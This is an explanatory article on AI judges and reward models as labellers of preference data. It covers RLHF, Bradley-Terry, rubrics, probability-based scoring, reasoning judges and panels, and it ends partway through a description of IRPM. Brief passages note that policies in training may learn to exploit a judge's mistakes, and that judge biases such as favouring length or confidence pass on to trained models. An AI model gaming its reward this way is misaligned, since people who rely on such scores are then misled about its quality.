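# AI judges as graders of preference data: language-model judges, reward models, and binary versus graded labels

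## What is an AI judge, and what does it label?

An AI judge is an AI model that labels the quality of responses written by a language model. A developer gives the judge a prompt and one or more responses, and the judge returns a label, such as "the first response is better" or "4 out of 5". Preference data consists of prompts, each with two or more responses, and these labels. Developers train language models on this data so that the models write more responses like the highly rated ones. In early 2022 the labels still came mostly from people. Many now come from AI judges, and models trained on those labels also learn the judges' errors.

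### The training pipeline

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question rather than an answer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the remedy in the form that most later work builds on, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a pretrained model. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The adjusted model then produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the responses from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that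 takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which is higher for responses that the contractors would probably prefer.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, answered another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers can repeat the cycle by labelling new responses from the improved policy and training a new reward model on them.

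Ouyang and colleagues named the result InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training on a comparatively small set of labels had improved perceived quality more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on labelled pairs, raising the probability of the better response and lowering that of the worse one. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Some tasks need no judge, because a program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests. Judges, human or AI, matter for tasks that a program cannot grade, such as advice, summaries, explanations and fiction.

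### Forms of label

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt, and the policy produces two responses. Response A advises blotting the stain, soaking it in cold water with detergent, washing the shirt, and keeping it out of the dryer until the stain is gone. Response B advises soaking the stain in white vinegar and dish soap, washing the shirt, and taking it to a dry cleaner if any colour remains. A judge could label this pair in several ways.

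| Form of label | What it records | For the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Binary preference | Which response is better | A is better |
| Graded preference | Which is better, and by how much | A is slightly better |
| Score | A number for each response | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 3 |
| Rubric result | Which criteria each response meets, added up | A gets 0.85, B gets 0.65 |

A rubric, as in the last row, is a list of criteria against which a judge checks a response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own rubric and each criterion a weight. In one version of their method, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately, and the response's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

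A small rubric for the shirt might have one criterion of each kind. The response should say to treat the stain before washing (essential), warn against the dryer (important), and say what to do if the first attempt fails (optional). Response A meets the first two and scores 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. Response B meets the first and third and scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Real rubrics are longer. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics with 7 to 20 items per prompt, which language models wrote with the help of reference answers. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall, although it doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

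Scores and graded preferences are both graded labels, and a rubric result is a score that shows how the judge reached it. Dropping the numbers turns a graded label into a binary one, but the binary label isn't enough to recover them, because "A is better" fits a pair scored 4 and 3 as well as a pair scored 5 and 1. The extra detail is useful only if it is reliable, and a judge that scores a pair 4 and 3 today might score it 5 and 3 tomorrow.

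### The Bradley-Terry model

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and a binary preference supplies only a comparison. The usual bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward, written r, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how likely one response is to win:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

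The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training a reward model uses the formula in reverse, starting from known labels and searching for rewards that make those labels probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B, so a surprising label changes the rewards more than an expected one.

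The predictions depend only on the gap between two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction, and a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. The gap reflects how often labellers choose A. If 73 of 100 choose A, the fitted gap is about 1, whether those 73 thought A slightly better or far better. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the reward model has to estimate this frequency from similar pairs. The formula also ranks all responses to a prompt from worst to best, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

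### The two kinds of AI judge

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a response, or a pair of responses, and writes a verdict or a score. Its instructions are in ordinary language, so a developer can change the criteria by rewriting them. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, the judge receives a user's request, the source code of two websites and a record of interaction with each, and picks the better site. An off-the-shelf model can do this without further training, which helps developers who lack the data or computing power to build a custom judge. A language model trained specifically for judging is also an LLM judge, as long as it writes its verdict.

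A reward model usually starts as a language model too, but its builders add a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. It follows no written instructions and gives no reasons, and it learns its standards from the labels in its training data. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* also trains a reward model on the website task, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and notes that, given enough data from the task, a reward model can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf LLM judge and cheaper to run.

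Often, an LLM judge labels a large set of pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. The original pipeline with human labellers also included an AI judge, because the reward model, rather than a person, scored the answers during reinforcement learning.

### From human feedback to AI feedback

The most obvious reason to replace human labellers is cost. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a human preference label costs from one dollar to more than ten, and an AI label less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model.

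An AI judge also saves time when a developer changes the goal of training, because it can relabel the whole dataset without a new round of hiring and instruction. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave this as one of their motives in *Constitutional AI*. They also considered future tasks that AI systems perform as well as people or better, where human labellers would struggle to tell a good response from a bad one. They wrote that an AI judge would help with these tasks only if its abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises and it stays faithful to human aims. They warned that handing the labelling to an AI also automates decisions about a model's behaviour and may obscure them.

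*Synthetic Data*, an overview by the publisher Manning of a chapter in Lambert's book, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise means errors that vary from label to label, which tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. Bias means errors that lean the same way every time, so collecting more labels does not remove them. For example, a judge that favors long answers will keep favoring them however many labels it produces. A common response is to have people label the difficult or sensitive cases and AI label the rest.

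Researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and later to improve summaries. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in March 2022, with people supplying every label. That December, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two responses according to a short list of written principles, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), after RLHF, the version with human feedback.

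In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared models trained with AI labels to models trained with human labels and found them comparable. They also tried a version with no reward model, in which an off-the-shelf LLM judge scored the policy's responses from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This avoids a weakness of the usual pipeline, where the reward model learns from an early policy's responses and becomes less reliable as the policy's later responses diverge from them.

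By 2025 the criteria were growing more detailed. Rubrics had mainly been used to test finished models, but Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used them as rewards for training on medical and scientific questions. Developers of large models have since adopted similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists four models from Chinese developers, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity, coherence and consistency over a long dialogue. The survey adds that such reports often document the practice only in part, so it is probably more common than the published record suggests.

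*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the largest departure from the 2022 pipeline. For tasks that no program can check, its developers dropped the reward model that outputs only a number. Instead, the policy judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The developers call this judge a "generative reward model", though it is an LLM judge in the sense above. They report that it needs only a small and varied set of human labels, whereas the contractors of 2022 ranked responses to 33,000 prompts.

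A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the move from human to AI feedback as a single substitution. The AI pipeline replaces the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that a model does. The important questions are then how closely the two probabilities match and how the mismatch affects a policy trained on the model's preferences.

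### Labelling training data and ranking finished models

Developers also use AI judges to rank finished models. The judge compares two models' answers to a set of test questions, and the model with more wins ranks higher. Findings from this use are relevant to labelling training data because the judge does the same task in both cases. It reads a prompt and some responses, then returns a verdict. A judge that favours long answers when it compares two chatbots will very likely favour them when it labels preference data.

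When a judge ranks models, its verdicts are averaged over many questions, so it can put two models in the right order even if it gets many single comparisons wrong. In training, each wrong label pushes the model slightly in the wrong direction. Training pairs can also be harder to judge, because both responses often come from the same policy and are more alike than answers from two different models would be. A policy in training also changes in response to the judge, unlike a finished model, and may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

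Researchers sometimes use the same judge for training and evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to reward their policies during training and to grade the finished ones on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training with rubrics beat training with a plain 1-to-10 rating by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed correct answers. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tests cover different subjects. But the GPQA-Diamond result is safer evidence of real improvement, since a policy cannot raise its score on a multiple-choice test by learning to write in ways that GPT-4o mini rates highly.

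## How does a language model turn a response into a label?

A language model continues text, so a developer who wants a label has to write a prompt that the model would naturally continue with a verdict. A program fills a template with the user's question, the response and some instructions, sends it to the judge, and then looks for a letter or a number in the judge's output. How the template is written and how the program reads the output can change the label, even when the judge and the response stay the same.

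### The judge's prompt

Most judge prompts state a task, some criteria, a scale or set of options, and an output format. In pointwise judging the model sees one response. A prompt for the wine-stained shirt could read:

> Rate the response to the question below. Consider whether the advice is correct, complete and easy to follow. Use a scale from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). Reply with the number only.
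>
> Question: How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?
>
> Response: [text]
>
> Score:

In pairwise judging the model sees two responses and chooses between them:

> Below are a question and two responses. Which response gives more correct and complete advice? Do not let the order of the responses affect your choice. Reply with "A" or "B" only.
>
> Question: How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?
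>
> Response A: [text]
>
> Response B: [text]
>
> Better response:

Listwise judging extends this to a longer list:

> Below are a question and four responses, labelled A to D. Rank the responses from best to worst by how correct and complete their advice is. Reply with the four letters in order, separated by commas.

The formats differ in how many prompts they require. Scoring n responses takes n prompts, and comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or twice that if the developer repeats each comparison with the order swapped. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, sampled five responses to each of 60,000 instructions. Comparing all ten pairs per instruction took 600,000 judgements, while scoring would have taken 300,000. A listwise prompt handles all five responses at once, but the task is harder.

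The criteria in the prompt also affect the label. Shi and colleagues compared a basic pairwise prompt with one that also told the judge to check facts and mark down needless length. They measured how often 11 open models agreed with human labels under each prompt. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the longer prompt raised agreement from 61.7% to 67.8%. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with several turns, it lowered agreement from 74.6% to 70.9%. One possible reason is that the people who labelled MT-Bench penalized length less than the prompt told the judges to. A prompt that works well on one kind of data needs to be tested again on another.

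### Extracting the label

The simplest way to get the label is to let the judge write its answer and search the text for the verdict. Judges don't always keep to the requested format, so the search needs fallback rules. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small and large judges, tries six rules in order of priority. It gives judges either 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a one-word verdict or 8,192 tokens for a reasoned one. Models that always reason before answering fail under the short limit because they use up the 10 tokens before they reach a verdict.

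Some programs assign a default label when they find no verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the lowest score for pointwise judging and a tie for comparisons. Rare defaults do little harm in an evaluation. In training data, though, defaulting to the lowest score would label a good response as terrible because of a formatting slip by the judge, so discarding the example seems safer.

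A developer can also get a label without having the model generate text. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program can look up the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the first position of the answer and choose the more probable one. This takes much less computation than generating text, and it always produces a label.

Because the program always returns a label, it has to pick the likelier of the two even when the model would probably have begun its answer with something else. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested five small open models by asking for a one-character answer and checking whether the most probable first token was one of the two labels. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult technical comparisons, three Qwen3 models would have begun with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. On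 924 such pairs, the program chose the same position after the responses were swapped in 90% of cases, nearly always the first position. When the judge could write out its answer, it chose the same position in 48% of cases.

Overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten test conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs anyway. Small details of the prompt had a large effect on how often judges opened with a verdict. Changing the labels from "X" and "Y" to "1" and "2" raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B did so from 51% to 68%. Even a valid first token can mislead, since on up to 5.5% of pairs, some judges opened with one letter and then concluded with the other. A developer can easily test how often a judge fails to open with a verdict before using its first-token probabilities, and the test needs no human labels.

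### Expected score and most likely score

The probabilities are also useful when the judge does open with a verdict. Suppose a judge scores two responses from 1 to 5 and gives these probabilities:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.40 |
| Response B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.55 |

A program that keeps only the most likely score records a tie at 4. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

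A: 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.40

B: 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.55

Response A is ahead by 0.85 points, a difference that the tie did not show. If some of the probability falls on tokens other than scores, the program first divides each score's probability by the total for all scores, so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

Averaging assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5. Another method avoids this assumption by calculating the probability that A would win if the program drew one score for each response at random. A wins whenever it gets 5 (0.40), and also when it gets 4 and B gets 3 (0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27), for a total of 0.67. The two tie with probability 0.33, and B never wins.

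Wang and colleagues tested how much the averaging helps. Their judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the scale ran from 1 to 9. The judges scored single responses, scored two responses together, or picked the better of two, each with and without writing a short explanation first. The tests used 2,985 RewardBench pairs, covering chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all the human labellers agreed. A judge earned one point for the right winner and half a point for a tie.

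The mean of the judge's score distribution was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test category. In pointwise scoring without explanations, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ties account for most of the difference. The most likely scores were equal on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and on those pairs the response with the higher mean was the right winner about 70% of the time. TrustJudge, a later method for making scores and comparisons agree, builds on the same idea.

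Using probabilities also made comparisons more accurate. Llama compared each pair of responses in both orders, with a tie as a third option, and its two verdicts often contradicted each other. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner gave 73.1% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 56.7% for choosing a winner in each order and then combining the verdicts.

The best format depended on the judge. GPT-4o did better at picking the winner of a pair (90.5% on RewardBench) than at scoring responses separately (88.0%), while Llama did better at separate scoring (79.3% against 74.2%). The researchers tried listwise judging only with GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it reached 86.8% when asked directly for a ranking and 83.7% when asked to make every pairwise comparison first. However, direct ranking was the most sensitive to the order of the responses.

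These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. The method also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which the APIs of frontier judges do not supply, so Villuri and colleagues tested only small open models. With a frontier judge, a developer can approximate the expected score by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers, at several times the cost.

### Constitutional AI's multiple-choice question

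In 2022, Bai and colleagues used a language model's answer probabilities to label responses for harmlessness. They showed the model a conversation, two possible responses marked (A) and (B), and a principle, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The prompt ended with "The answer is:". They then rescaled the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) to add up to 1. For example, if the model gave (A) 0.60 and (B) 0.20, the label would be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

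The judge in this procedure was usually a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant, so the researchers put several solved examples before each question. They also drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the resulting reward model more robust than one based on a single principle. They produced 182,831 labels this way.

A label of 0.75 is called a soft label, and a label of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser is a hard one. The difference affects the reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula. For a soft label q in favour of A, the training penalty is

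−q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

This penalty is smallest when the predicted probability that A wins equals q. With q = 0.75, that happens when the two rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. With a hard label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so training pushes the rewards apart even when the judge's probability was close to 0.5. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results, and suspected this was because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 75% probability were right about 75% of the time.

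A soft label records how confident the judge is that A is better, not how much better A is, since a judge can be certain even when the difference is small.

The researchers also had the judge think step by step before answering. By the end of its reasoning the model had usually named its choice, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. Under the tighter limit, a judge that was 98% sure of A produced a label of 0.60, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. Since nearly all the probabilities were extreme, nearly all the labels became 0.60 or 0.40, which recorded the judge's choice but not its degree of confidence.

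### Reasoning before the verdict

Wang and colleagues measured the same narrowing in later models. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time on a 9-point scale, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over scores averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. The spread was also smaller with an explanation for the other judge measured, and in every format. Once a judge has written that a response contains a serious error, the score is almost settled, although a different explanation might have led to a different score.

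Losing the spread makes the expected score less useful. Dropping the explanation raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 percentage points with expected scores, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. But the smaller models needed the explanation to pick the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

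A short explanation is different from the long reasoning that newer models learn to do in training on mathematics and code. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models, which have a thinking mode that can be switched on or off. They compared this mode with cheaper and dearer ways of improving a plain verdict. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the results on RewardBench were:

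| Method | Average accuracy | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 79.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| Several verdicts combined | 80.0% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0× |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 85.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4× |
| Thinking mode | 89.7% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8× |

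Thinking added about 10.5 percentage points while using less than twice the computation. Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks and difficult chat questions. A rubric did better on safety, probably because deciding whether a refusal was appropriate depends on a policy that the judge cannot infer on its own. Even with thinking on, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on safety and difficult chat.

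In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check steps. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases that got worse, the judge had brought in considerations irrelevant to the question. The researchers therefore built a router that decides, for each pair, whether reasoning is worth the extra computation.

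Stronger judges may need the explanation less. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing it on difficult comparisons made weaker models much less consistent, while the consistency of a few top models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

The finding that thinking helps judges is compatible with the finding that short explanations hurt them. Wang and colleagues used models that weren't trained in long reasoning, and explanations did the most harm when the scores were read from the probabilities. Jayarao and colleagues compared only written verdicts, so their baseline without thinking didn't benefit from expected scores. The evidence favours a reasoning model for tasks where something can be verified. For matters of taste, a direct score read from the probabilities may be as good and takes less computation.

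### Reference answers

A judge that doesn't know the right answer can compare the response with one that a stronger model or a person has written. Shi and colleagues tested 11 judges on five sets of human-labelled pairs. The judges' average accuracy was 79.1% with reference answers from GPT-4o and 72.3% with the basic prompt.

The gain depended on the prompt's instructions for using the reference. Two earlier prompts that supplied the same kind of reference with little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. The better prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference, see how the reference met the request, and discourage material that went beyond it. Weak judges gained most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. References also raised agreement between different judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of pairs.

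A reference helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to mark answers strictly by the reference. This imitates a case where the facts have changed since the judge's training. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the reference exactly, and neither more detailed instructions nor step-by-step prompting fixed this. Newer and reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell to 49.3%.

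### The choice of scale

Developers usually pick a scale by habit. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models and 12 graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one set is consistently higher, even if both rank the items the same way. Agreement between the average model score and the average human score was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

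The 0–5 scale is a reasonable default on this evidence, but its advantage is small and varies by task. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, though each task had only 25 items. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers and provides little evidence about how many grades a judge can distinguish.

The type of task affected agreement more than the scale did. Agreement was 0.83 to 0.93 for judging toxicity and similarity of meaning, and 0.46 to 0.58 for summaries and open-ended answers. The models were also less consistent with themselves on open-ended answers. When the researchers converted each model's MT-Bench scores to a common range, the correlation across the three scales averaged only 0.74. Mixing scores from different scales in one dataset would therefore add errors that rescaling cannot remove.

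Wang and colleagues compared scales of 9 and 99 grades. With the longer scale, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.0% to 81.7% for the most likely score and from 88.0% to 86.7% for the expected score. Llama's expected scores were equally accurate on both scales. Finer grades did not help when the probabilities already captured fine distinctions. In pairwise judging, extra options made it harder to identify the better response. Llama, with explanations, scored 74.2% when it could only choose the better response, 73.2% when it could also declare a tie, and 70.0% when "much better" in either direction was added.

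### Panels of judges

A majority vote among several judges should correct some of their individual mistakes, provided the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

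The value of a panel depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. For k judges with an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Using models from different developers did little to help, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

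The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On a second dataset of the same type, the best judge was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, which would have been almost impossible if the judges' errors were independent. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

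Many of the sentences were ambiguous by design, which might explain some of the shared errors, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 votes on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a task much closer to labelling preference data. The best judge scored 95.5% on those pairs, while the panel scored 92.7%.

Verga and colleagues reported in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) that panels of smaller models outperform a single large judge. Kohli reconciles the two results by noting that the earlier work compared panels with the average judge, which a panel can beat because individual quirks cancel out. Finding the best judge requires correct labels to test against. A developer who has such labels can pick the best judge and run it alone instead of running nine. Without them, a developer can still use a small panel to avoid relying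 on a poor judge. Five judges provided 90% of the independence that Kohli measured for nine.

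## How does a reward model differ from a prompted judge?

A prompted judge follows written instructions, while a reward model learns its standards from labelled examples, sometimes millions of them. Developers have also combined the two approaches in judges that learn from labelled pairs but still write out a verdict.

### Inside a reward model

A language model represents the text it has read as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Its last layer turns this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To build a reward model, a developer replaces that layer with one that multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

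r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h is the vector at the end of the response, w is the list of weights, and r is the reward. The new weights usually start out random, so the first rewards are meaningless. Training with the Bradley-Terry formula adjusts these weights, and usually the rest of the network, until preferred responses tend to get higher rewards.

The choice of starting model matters because a reward model inherits its knowledge. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built reward models from several language models, using the same sets of preference data. In mathematics, reward models based on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters beat those based on Llama models with 70 billion, probably because the Qwen models are strong at mathematics. That knowledge helps because a label records only which of two solutions is better, and a network needs some mathematics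 to learn why.

### Labels at one remove

A trained reward model can score any number of new responses. Suppose a policy writes four answers about the wine-stained shirt, and the reward model gives them 2.3, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.6. Reinforcement learning uses these numbers as rewards. For direct preference optimisation, a program can pair the first answer with the last and label the first as better. A developer can also show the user only the highest-scoring answer, a method called best-of-N sampling.

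The reward model scores these four answers by predicting what the original labellers would have preferred, without any person reading them. Training on these scores therefore passes both the labellers' habits and the reward model's own errors to the policy. If the labellers tended to choose confident answers, the reward model will probably reward confidence, and the policy will learn to sound confident.

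The chain is longer in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained a large judge to predict which of two stories posted on Reddit had more votes. It then trained smaller judges on the large judge's verdicts and used the smaller judges to train policies to write fiction. The large judge matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and one of the smaller judges matched the large judge on 83%. If their errors were independent, the smaller judge would match the votes on only about 69% of pairs (0.79 × 0.83 + 0.21 × 0.17). These judges wrote verdicts instead of outputting rewards, but errors accumulate in the same way with reward models.

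### Judges that write a critique first

A standard reward model is a language model without the layer that produces words. A generative reward model keeps that layer and learns from preference data to write a verdict, often after writing a critique. Despite its name, it is a kind of LLM judge.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared several designs based on Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest learned to output the letter of the better response. Another learned to reason before giving its verdict. The researchers had the model judge each pair several times, then used direct preference optimisation to make reasoning that led to the correct verdict more likely than reasoning that led to the wrong one. This needed only the original labels, since the model wrote the reasoning itself.

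The reasoning judge did best on unfamiliar prompts. After training on pairs about mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley-Terry reward model was right on about 94% of held-out pairs from the same dataset, compared with 90.2% for the reasoning judge and 68.8% for untrained Llama. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the reward model fell below the 50% expected from guessing, while the reasoning judge reached 87.2% and untrained Llama 76.6%. The differences were smaller after training on general instructions. The reward model and the reasoning judge were then about equally accurate on held-out pairs, and the reasoning judge was ahead on RewardBench. Part of its lead came from extra computation, because the judges that wrote text took a majority vote over 32 attempts, which added 4 to 5 percentage points on RewardBench.

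The source of the critiques also mattered. In one variant, the judge learned to imitate justifications written by a model that had been given the correct answer. This judge matched the best reasoning judge on familiar pairs but did worse than untrained Llama on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspected that it reasoned differently on new prompts because the justifications were too unlike its own writing.

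### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Later projects, including J1, RM-R1 and RRM, trained judges to reason through reinforcement learning. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge reads a labelled pair and produces, for example, eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. A program gives a reward of 1 to each verdict that matches the label and 0 to the others. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight verdicts are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct chain gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the correct chains more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every value is zero and the pair provides no training signal.

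Raychev and colleagues compared ways of training a judge with 4 billion parameters on pairs of stories:

| Training method | Agreement with the large judge |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own successful reasoning | 60.7% |
| Imitating a larger model's reasoning | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

GRPO rewards a judge only for its verdict, so faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer still counts as a success. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also an imperfect guide to its usefulness in training. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate than those that reasoned, but usually produced better policies.

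The same approach can teach a judge to apply rubrics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade each response against every criterion. The median grade becomes the label, which limits the effect of one model's mistake. Training then rewards the judge for matching these labels and formatting its output correctly.

### Learning to score from comparisons

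Most of these judges compare two responses at a time, so comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 judgements. Scoring each candidate separately would take only 100, but training a judge to write scores usually requires responses that people have scored individually, and those scores cost more to collect than comparisons.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained such a judge from comparisons. The name stands for intergroup relative preference modelling. A Bradley-Terry reward model already learns separate scores from comparisons, and IRPM extends the idea to a judge that writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10. Because this judge can give the same response a different score each time, the method compares groups of scores. For each labelled pair, training works as follows:

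1. The judge reads the preferred response on its own and writes four critiques, each with a score. It does the same for the rejected response, and never sees the two together.
2. A program calculates the average score of each group.
3. Each score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the rejected group's average and −1 if not. Each score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the preferred group's average and −1 if not.
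4. GRPO compares the rewards within each group and makes the more successful critiques and scores more likely.

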